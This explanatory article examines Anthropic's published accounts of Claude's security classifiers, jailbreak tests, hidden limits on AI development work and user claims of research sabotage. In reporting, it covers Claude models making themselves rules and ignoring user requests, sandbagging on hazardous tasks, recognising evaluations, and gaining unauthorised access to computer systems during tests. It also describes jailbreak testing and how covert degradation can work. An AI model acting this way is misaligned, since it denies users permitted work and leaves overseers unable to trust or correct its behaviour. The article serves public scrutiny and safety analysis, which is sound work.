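# Anthropic's disclosures about Claude on security tasks and AI research sabotage, and how outsiders judge them

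## What Anthropic publishes and the terms used to describe model behaviour

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, and Claude is its family of large language models, which are programs that answer questions, write code and can work on a task for hours with little supervision. Anthropic publishes a good deal about how Claude behaves in two sensitive areas, security work and AI research. Security skills help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic limits what the public can get from Claude in this area. In AI research, Anthropic restricts some of Claude's help and also tests whether Claude might secretly sabotage the work.

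Disputes about both tend to start from an ordinary situation. For example, a user might ask Claude to speed up a ten-hour training script, the program that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until the network does its job well. If the result is disappointing, or there is no result at all, the user has eight possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens to the script | Who causes it | What the user sees |
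|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Claude declines to work on it. | The model, as trained, or the company's safeguard | The refusal |
| Fallback | A weaker Claude model takes over and gets it down to seven hours. | The company | A notice and the weaker model's name |
| Hidden degradation | The system quietly steers Claude to a nine-hour version, though Claude could have reached four. | The company | A normal-looking answer |
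| Training-time limit | Claude does its best and reaches seven hours, because Anthropic held back the relevant skill in training. | The company | A normal-looking answer; the limit shows up in comparisons with other models |
| Ordinary mistake | The script now runs fast but reads the same slice of data over and over. | The model | The fault, on checking |
| Overcaution | Claude makes itself a rule against touching the data files, then keeps to it after the user asks for a change there. | The model | The ignored request, if the user reads the log |
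| Research sabotage | Claude plants a slow step on purpose and reports success. | The model | Apparent help; perhaps the fault, but no motive |
| Sandbagging | Claude could write the four-hour version and deliberately hands over the nine-hour one. | The model | An apparently honest effort |

### Telling the explanations apart

In a refusal, the model or a safeguard around it openly declines the request. The safeguard is usually a classifier, a separate automatic check that reads the conversation and flags it as belonging to a restricted subject. A fallback begins with the same kind of flag, but the system then sends the request to a weaker model and notifies the user. Either can affect harmless work, in which case the flag is a false positive. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers read files, search results and stored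 memory as well as the typed message, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger them. The same page lists distributed training infrastructure among the restricted subjects, so a script for a single graphics card should pass, but one that spreads its work over many machines might be flagged.

Hidden degradation means that a system deliberately gives users a worse answer without telling them. Anthropic built this into a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, for some AI development work, and dropped the practice within days, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic described the policy in the model's documentation from the start, but users could not know whether it had affected a particular answer.

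With a training-time limit, the developer holds back a skill while training the model, and nothing switches on or off during use. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch post for Fable 5.2, in which Anthropic disclosed such a limit on certain AI research skills, including the optimisation of kernels, the small programs that run directly on an AI chip. To the user, this looks just like hidden degradation, since a weaker answer arrives without notice. But a training-time limit applies equally to every user and request, so anyone can measure it, whereas hidden degradation depends on what the system infers the user is doing.

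The remaining explanations concern the model itself. Ordinary mistakes can look deliberate, so an unwanted change that the model doesn't mention is weak evidence of bad intent. Breunig, running machine learning experiments with Claude, found that an offhand remark could lead the model to change many settings on the next run without saying so. Models from other developers behaved similarly, and written instructions on experimental method largely fixed the problem.

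Anthropic uses the word "overcaution" for a narrower fault. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the company spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus describing Claude getting "overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules. The term is a kind one, because a model that drops an instruction without reporting it has failed its user, even if it did so out of caution, and outsiders can find that failure hard to distinguish from sabotage.

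Research sabotage means that a model secretly acts to make research fail or mislead while appearing to help. Critics also used the word for Anthropic's hidden limits of June 2026, but "hidden degradation" is more exact there because the company, rather than the model, decided to make the answers worse. Anthropic has also used "sabotage" more broadly. It is the title of the first threat from autonomous AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. By June the company had renamed that threat "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning heavily trusted systems whose actions could make a later catastrophe more likely. One route it considered was a model undermining research at other large AI developers. Aggrieved users allege roughly the same thing about their own projects, on a much smaller scale.

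Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. It overlaps with sabotage when the task is research, but it matters most in safety testing, because a model that hides a dangerous skill looks safer than it is. Anthropic saw a mild form of this in June 2026, when a version of its newest model without the usual harmlessness safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks. The company judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

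### The documents

When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests, safeguards and known faults. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister release Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it. Outside evaluators ran others, among them the independent non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch a model, but they test particular abilities, which is a much smaller job than reviewing the whole card.

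Anthropic also revises its cards. Two days after publishing this one, it replaced the passage on the hidden limits and recorded the change in a log at the front. Logging the change is good practice, but readers of the revised card will not find the original description in its former place. Anthropic also summarises its system cards in plain language on a website called the Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

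A risk report covers all of Anthropic's models, rather than one new model as a system card does, and presents the company's case for how much danger they pose with their safeguards in place. Anthropic publishes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks. They are due every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy. If a significantly more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of how it changes the assessment of risk, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

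Outside review is strongest for this kind of document. The forerunner of the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025 and assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. Two colleagues reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it independently. Anthropic showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

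Later rules made review more regular but not fully independent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, to request reviews and to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

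In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). But the June system card had already rated alignment risk "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic does not seem to have distinguished firmly between the two grades before August.

Anthropic publishes incident reports after events, with no fixed schedule. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to the company's 30 July disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's staff write these reports, and outside involvement varies. Anthropic found one further incident only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and UK AISI published an account of a separate incident from its own testing.

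Support pages are help articles that explain what a user will see when a safeguard acts and which settings control it. Anthropic updates them as the safeguards change. They list no outside reviewer, but outside review is hardly necessary because customers can try most of what the pages describe.

Staff posts on social media are the quickest and least formal source. When users accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026, the company's answer came in posts on X by Arbus. According to KIberblick's German article *Claude als Saboteur?* (28 November 2026), Anthropic had issued no official statement by then, although Arbus wrote as "we". Pearl asked the company for comment but received no reply. Such posts give the public an answer within days, but outsiders cannot tell how much internal checking each statement received.

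### Fable and Mythos

Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. At first those users were partners defending critical software. By November, as Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply through verification programmes. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the request falls back to Opus, a separate line of Claude models.

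A test score for Mythos shows what the underlying model can do, while a score for Fable shows what the public gets. Anthropic notes in the June card which of the two it tested. Vetted users still face some restrictions. The training-time limit announced in November is in the weights that both releases share, and both also fall back to an Opus model on a few AI development topics.

The models and events that matter most are these:

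- 28 October 2025: Anthropic publishes its pilot sabotage risk report, together with METR's review.
- February 2026: Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report under the new version of its policy.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 11 June it has replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses three cases of unauthorised access during security tests. UK AISI reports another on 4 August.
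- August 2026: Anthropic's new Risk Report raises the estimate of misalignment risk to "low".
- 1 September 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appears. Opus 5.5 follows the same month.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with the training-time limit on some AI research skills.
- 24 November 2026: complaints that Claude sabotages machine learning work begin to spread on X. Arbus answers at length on 27 November.

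### Who can check a claim

Claims about Claude fall into three grades, according to who is in a position to verify them.

Any user can test some claims. For example, users can see whether a fallback notice appears. They can also test the effects of a training-time limit by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel problems and comparing the results. Breunig points to a public benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scored below GLM-5.3, a rival model.

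Accusations by users should be treated the same way. Outsiders can judge them if they have a full record of the session or an experiment they can repeat. Breunig, writing on 27 November, had seen only screenshots and hearsay. Getting Claude to confess does not help. Breunig observes that models will usually apologise to an angry user even after good work, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked researchers to check its statements about itself against other evidence.

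Other claims can be checked only by an evaluator with special access. Anthropic gives some outside testers versions of a model without harmlessness training, which no customer can obtain, and it has shared internal transcripts with METR. Testers can use this kind of access to look for sandbagging or to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Even with this access, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of it in Mythos 5, and the recognition did not always appear in the model's text.

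Outsiders have to take the company's word for the rest. Anthropic states that it does not alter Fable 5.2's AI research skills while serving the model to users, and Arbus states that the company has not trained Claude to sabotage work. A user could test the first statement by sending the same task many times, sometimes presented as frontier AI development, and comparing the quality of the answers. A consistent gap would be suspicious, but finding no gap would prove little, because the framing might not have set off the trigger. An evaluator with a test copy of the model learns only about that copy, and would need to see the live service or the training records to learn more. Anthropic's record gives reasons both to trust and to doubt its word, since it built the hidden limits of June 2026 but disclosed them in its own system card.

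## Cybersecurity requests passed to a weaker model

The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is far better at attacking software than anything Anthropic had previously sold to the public. In one test from the June 2026 system card, Anthropic gave models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to build a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model open to everyone. Anthropic wanted the public to have the new model's other abilities without this one, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers that pass security requests to Opus 4.8.

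### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital analyst uploads the logs from a hacked laptop and asks Fable 5 to work out what the intruder did. The steps in this example follow Anthropic's description in the card.

A probe screens the request first. It is a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The activations reflect the whole conversation, so both the analyst's question and the intruder's commands in the uploaded logs affect the probe's result. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

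If the probe flags an exchange, the exchange goes to a second language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful security exchanges, then added imitations of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a safeguard) and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself, because these allow large-scale abuse. Screening with the probe first means that Anthropic runs the more computationally intensive classifier on only part of the traffic, but anything the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

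The safeguards can flag a task late. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-writing against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Our analyst might therefore be well into the investigation when the model changes.

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the request and a notice names the model. Companies that build Claude into their own software use the API, a programming interface, which by default blocks the request and returns a reason and a category code. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback or write their own. Anthropic generally describes the safeguard as a fallback, but API customers get a refusal unless they set one up.

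Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so a request that falls back to it may be blocked again. Without the safeguards, it could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in a set of open-source projects, and with them about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, which took the figures from that model's system card.

If Opus 4.8 does answer, how much the user loses depends on the task. The gap between the models is very large for building exploits but small for reproducing a known vulnerability from a description, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. None of the security tests in the card measures how well a model reads logs after a break-in, so Anthropic's results do not show how much worse the analyst's answer would be.

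### Tests of whether attackers could get through

Most of the published evidence on these safeguards concerns dangerous requests that get past them. Anthropic collected the main results in the June card.

| Who tested | What they tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | No compliance with harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks | Covers single messages, not long tasks |
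| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; partial success on longer tasks after about two more days | Interim results from a short test |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task | A different model; no API access |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, none successful | Few attempts over a short period |
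| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards | Mostly simple tasks |

The partner's zero and UK AISI's quick success are compatible because the partner tried jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI developed its own. The zero therefore describes resistance to known attacks and doesn't show how likely a skilled attacker is to fail. UK AISI could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks in the time available. It also warned against judging the strength of Fable's safeguards relative to others by the time it had needed.

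In the bug bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all dangerous security tasks at once. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 cited this result from "over 1,000 hours of testing" as evidence for Fable's classifiers. But nearly all of the attempts were in the public competition, where participants attacked Opus 4.8. The competition used the same second-stage classifier as Fable and the same training data for the probe, but Anthropic had trained that probe on Opus 4.8 rather than on Fable's own model. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which help a real attacker. Anthropic lists these limits in the card.

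Together, the results support Anthropic's modest conclusion that breaking the safeguards is very hard but possible. They provide almost no evidence about how the safeguards treat harmless requests, although one outside tester, a company called ALICE, noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline work that could serve attack or defence. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. However, those prompts covered 16 policy areas, and a refusal meant that the model declined to engage, so a prompt that a classifier wrongly sent to Opus 4.8 would not count as a refusal if Opus answered it.

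### Complaints, and what the under-5% figure leaves out

Security professionals soon ran into the false positives. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the system had routed his routine work, including incident response, detection and basic forensics, away from Fable 5. This work was similar to the hospital analyst's request. CSO suggested that the safeguards might be broader than Anthropic's description implied.

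Anthropic had already conceded part of this in the launch post, where it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". It explained in the card that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The company and its critics therefore agreed that the safeguards caught harmless work, but how much they caught remained an open question.

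Anthropic answered that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure comes from the company's own early data, which cannot describe the public's use of the model because the post appeared on launch day. The figure also combines security with other subjects, including biology and chemistry, where Anthropic was deliberately sending most requests to Opus 4.8. Most importantly, it includes every fallback, whether or not the request was dangerous.

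An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that 40,000 of 1,000,000 sessions (4%) fall back, that 1,000 sessions (1 in 1,000) are dangerous, and that the classifiers catch 990 (99%) of the dangerous ones. Then only about 2.5% of the fallbacks are justified, and the other 39,010 hit harmless sessions. These classifiers are still good by most standards, since they miss just ten dangerous sessions and leave about 96% of the harmless ones alone. But there are so many harmless sessions that even a small error rate among them produces far more fallbacks than the dangerous sessions do.

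If 1 session in 100 is dangerous instead, and everything else stays the same, the classifiers catch 9,900 dangerous sessions and about 25% of the fallbacks are justified. The overall fallback rate is still 4%. The under-5% figure therefore can't show how many fallbacks are mistakes without two other numbers: how common dangerous sessions are and how many of them the classifiers catch.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose security professionals account for 20,000 of the million sessions, and 10,000 of those fall back from Fable 5. If 30,000 of the other 980,000 sessions also fall back, the overall rate is again 4%, but it is 50% for security professionals and about 3% for everyone else. The average doesn't show severity either, because a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with fifty.

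The safeguard may be worthwhile even if few fallbacks are justified. If a single dangerous session could lead to a serious attack, and a fallback gives most users only a slightly weaker answer, then dozens of mistakes for every real catch may be acceptable. Anthropic relies on roughly this reasoning, which is persuasive for general users. It is weaker for security professionals, because the mistakes mostly affect them and some of them are trying to stop the same attacks.

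### The June suspension and the new classifier

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

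According to CyberScoop, the order came after Amazon and another cybersecurity researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable within days of its release, and the administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same. In the Amazon case, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the bypass was dangerous. The company found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and models from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, and its post omits the details an outsider would need to repeat the comparison.

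Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, as Stan reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026). Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their systems with the best AI available. He also argued that weaker defences among allies would harm the United States too. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" and feared that it would push customers towards Chinese models.

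These arguments apply much better to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5. The magazine's two examples of what defenders stood to lose, at Mozilla and Cloudflare, mainly involved Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to selected partners. Fable 5 already sent most specialised security work to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. If its safeguards worked as Anthropic described, defenders lost a better general coding model but little specialised security help when they lost Fable 5.

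The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

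Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. By its own account, the company had accepted more false positives to block something that weaker models could do anyway. That may have been a reasonable way to get the model back online, but it meant the June figure of under 5% no longer described the product people were using.

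### The published categories of security work

Soon after the redeployment, Anthropic published a much more detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. It sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised mock attacks), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
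| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Dual-use work can serve either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic acknowledged that professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and that a mock attack differs from a real one in who carries it out and with whose permission. A classifier reading a conversation can't establish who the user is or whether they have permission.

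The list gave users a way to check Anthropic's decisions. It classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so rerouting Lee's incident response work in June was a false positive by Anthropic's own July standard. The hospital analyst's request should not be rerouted either.

It may still fail because of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A scan of a public system may be innocent, for example, but Anthropic intends to block many such requests. Its false-positive rate would therefore look much lower if it counted only mistakes in the benign category and left out the harmless dual-use work it blocks on purpose. Requests that pass the classifier may still be monitored. *Anthropic widens Fable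 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the possible responses as allowing, monitoring or blocking a request.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities is particularly hard to apply. Fable 5 is allowed to find only flaws that other widely available models could find. The system has to judge how hard a flaw is to find during the search itself, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic recognised the same problem in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published alongside the categories. The scale runs from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

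### Looser safeguards in later models

Anthropic extended fallback to its Opus line with Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, requests to generate exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities may fall back to Opus 4.8, while scanning source code remains allowed. The same security rules apply to Opus 5.5, which also has a fallback for a few AI development topics.

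According to the help page, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the request.

When a classifier blocks a request before Claude has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it if the subject is biology, distillation (extracting Claude's abilities to train another model) or frontier AI development, but not if it is security. Anthropic explains that the three charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This implies that security had a higher rate than those three, and that Anthropic had estimates good enough to base its charges on. The page doesn't give the rates themselves.

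With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept the extra safeguards on the public model but loosened them. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This suggests that Anthropic was losing business because of false positives, so it had a commercial as well as a technical reason to reduce them.

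Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic maintained the safeguards were as strong as before. This reduction cannot be multiplied with the earlier one to show that Fable 5.2 interferes about 80% less than Fable 5 did, because the earlier figure measures interventions per session for some users, while this one measures blocked requests in a test.

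Still, the November figure implies that more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary, provided that Fable 5.2 faced the same requests and stopped as many dangerous ones. In that case, nearly all of the blocks that disappeared had been stopping harmless requests. If the new safeguards were weaker, some of those blocks may have been useful.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic offers identity verification to professionals whose work the classifiers still block. This makes sense, because a mock attack differs from a real one in who carries it out and whether they have permission. In June the verification programme covered Opus 4.8, which Anthropic recommended for dual-use security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the wider version that the company introduced in October. It has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized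 Access, and covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models.

An organisation applies once, describes its security work, proves its identity and confirms that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places the applicant at the highest level it qualifies for. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth. Existing members of Project Glasswing, the partner scheme through which Anthropic first released Mythos, move to that level without a new review for current models.

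The programme is least useful to people who work alone. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters need a paid plan and can apply only for Defense Access, although Anthropic's July list puts bug bounties in the same high-risk category as penetration testing. For consultants, approval covers their organisation's own code and systems. Work on a customer's systems, which is nearly all that many penetration testers do, requires a separate application for each service.

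Anthropic also says it may turn an organisation down if it can't confirm what the organisation does, or if it worries that a foreign government could force the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they leave a lot to Anthropic's discretion, and it can narrow or withdraw access after granting it. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

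Anthropic's pages do not always agree about the rules. The help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 says Opus 5.5 is not in the programme, while the October page lists it as included. The help page is probably older. A more important discrepancy concerns malware analysis. In July, Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering as benign work that Fable 5's classifiers should let through. In October, it warned that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, and told affected professionals to apply for verification. Either Anthropic had changed the rule, or it was sending people to an application form to get around a known false positive.

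### Which figures users can check

A security team could also measure the classifiers' false positive rate on its own work by running a fixed set of harmless tasks from Anthropic's benign list through the API with fallback off and counting how many are blocked. Running the same tasks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would test whether the promised reduction applied to them. The result might not carry over to other customers, because Anthropic has begun to consider how much it trusts each account.

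Outsiders can't verify company-wide rates such as the under-5% figure, the 60% reduction for some users or the 55% drop in early tests, because only Anthropic has the traffic needed to do so. Anthropic could also publish more useful data, since it requires traffic on Fable and Mythos models to be kept for 30 days, with some exemptions, and lists finding false positives as one of the purposes.

Users cannot repeat the outside partner's finding of zero compliance either, because Anthropic has not identified the partner or the requests. UK AISI's results deserve more trust because Anthropic printed them in the institute's own words, including the unwelcome parts, and the institute could publicly object if it were misquoted. CAISI's praise for the safeguards should carry less weight because it is public only as a paraphrase in Anthropic's post, without a description of the tests.

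## Hidden limits on AI development work in Fable 5, June 2026

From the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at some frontier AI development, meaning work on building the most advanced models, without telling the people affected. By contrast, users see a notice or an error when Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards act. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

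### The original and revised wording

Anthropic described the limits in section 1.5 of the system card, then rewrote the section on 11 June. The first version is still available because outsiders copied it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the passage in full, and Willison (2026) posted a matching excerpt the same day.

| | Card of 9 June | Card as revised on 11 June |
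|---|---|---|
| Treatment of a flagged request | Fable 5 answers with reduced effectiveness | The latest Opus model answers in Anthropic's apps; the API blocks the request by default |
| What the user learns | Nothing: the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" | The name of the model that answered, or a reason for the refusal |
| Methods | Prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, given as examples | Classifiers that trigger a fallback |
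| Examples of targeted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design | The same |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure; Anthropic expects no effect on most AI research |

The changelog at the front of the revised card is good evidence that Anthropic changed the policy, but it doesn't reliably show what the earlier policy was. It doesn't mention that Anthropic removed the estimates of traffic and organisations, or that it dropped one of its stated reasons, "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It does list a deleted footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguards (whether they still behaved as intended), but the footnote's text is no longer in the card.

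Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These statements don't conflict with the dropped reason, because a model can be useful to a rival long before it reaches either point. But they mean that Anthropic was withholding help at a level of ability well below the threshold for automated research in its own safety policy.

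### What the limits covered and how they could work

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. A pretraining pipeline is the software that prepares the text and feeds it to the model. Distributed training infrastructure splits the work across many chips. Someone adding a chatbot to a shop's website does none of this, but an academic training a small model on 16 graphics chips does some of it. The card did not define where "frontier" work begins.

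Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. For example, if an engineer asks how to stop 2,000 chips from waiting for one another during training, the system could add an instruction, hidden from the engineer, for Claude to give only textbook advice.

A steering vector changes the model's activations instead. Researchers can run a model on expert code and beginner's code, for example, and subtract the average activations for the expert code from those for the beginner's code. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that points from expert towards beginner. While the model writes its answer, the system replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A small *α* might make the code slightly more amateurish, while a large one can make the output incoherent.

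Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on without changing the model's original weights. One common form adjusts a large table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers, while two thin tables of 10,000 by 8 hold 160,000 in total. A company could train an add-on to give weaker answers on one subject and load it only for flagged requests.

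Anthropic did not say which of the three methods it used or how much weaker the answers became. With all three, Fable 5 still handles the request, so there is no other model to name in a notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the first design switched users to a less capable model, but the original wording rules that out.

The 0.03% estimate is also a poor measure of the effect on the organisations most affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would have reached 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If those organisations instead used Claude ten times as much as average, the share would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

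### Anthropic's reasons

In both versions of the section, Anthropic said its main concern was the pace of AI development. It feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic wanted a technical limit as well because a written rule doesn't stop customers who are willing to break it.

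Anthropic later gave national security as a reason for the safeguards. A company spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising an adversary's chips. Chip design was on the original list of targets, so national security may have been part of Anthropic's thinking all along. But neither version of section 1.5 mentions it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company had left out a real reason or found a more persuasive one once the criticism began.

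When Anthropic apologized, it said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows the last attempt failed, and can reword the request until the notices stop. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had already suggested this as a possible reason, and pointed to a UK AISI technique that improves its prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. Anthropic said that without notices revealing the boundary, it could target the limits more narrowly and launch sooner with few false positives.

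The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't hide its limits from hackers too, if hiding them works so well. This may be partly because a hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, while an engineer whose training job takes nine hours can't easily tell that it could have taken four. But that explanation makes the hidden limits harder to defend, because it means they worked best where honest users were least able to check what they had received.

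### The backlash and the reversal

Anthropic's launch post listed three areas that the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred, and did not mention AI development. Readers found the passage in the system card, and Goldman reported that criticism spread within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Others, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the policy "secret sabotage".

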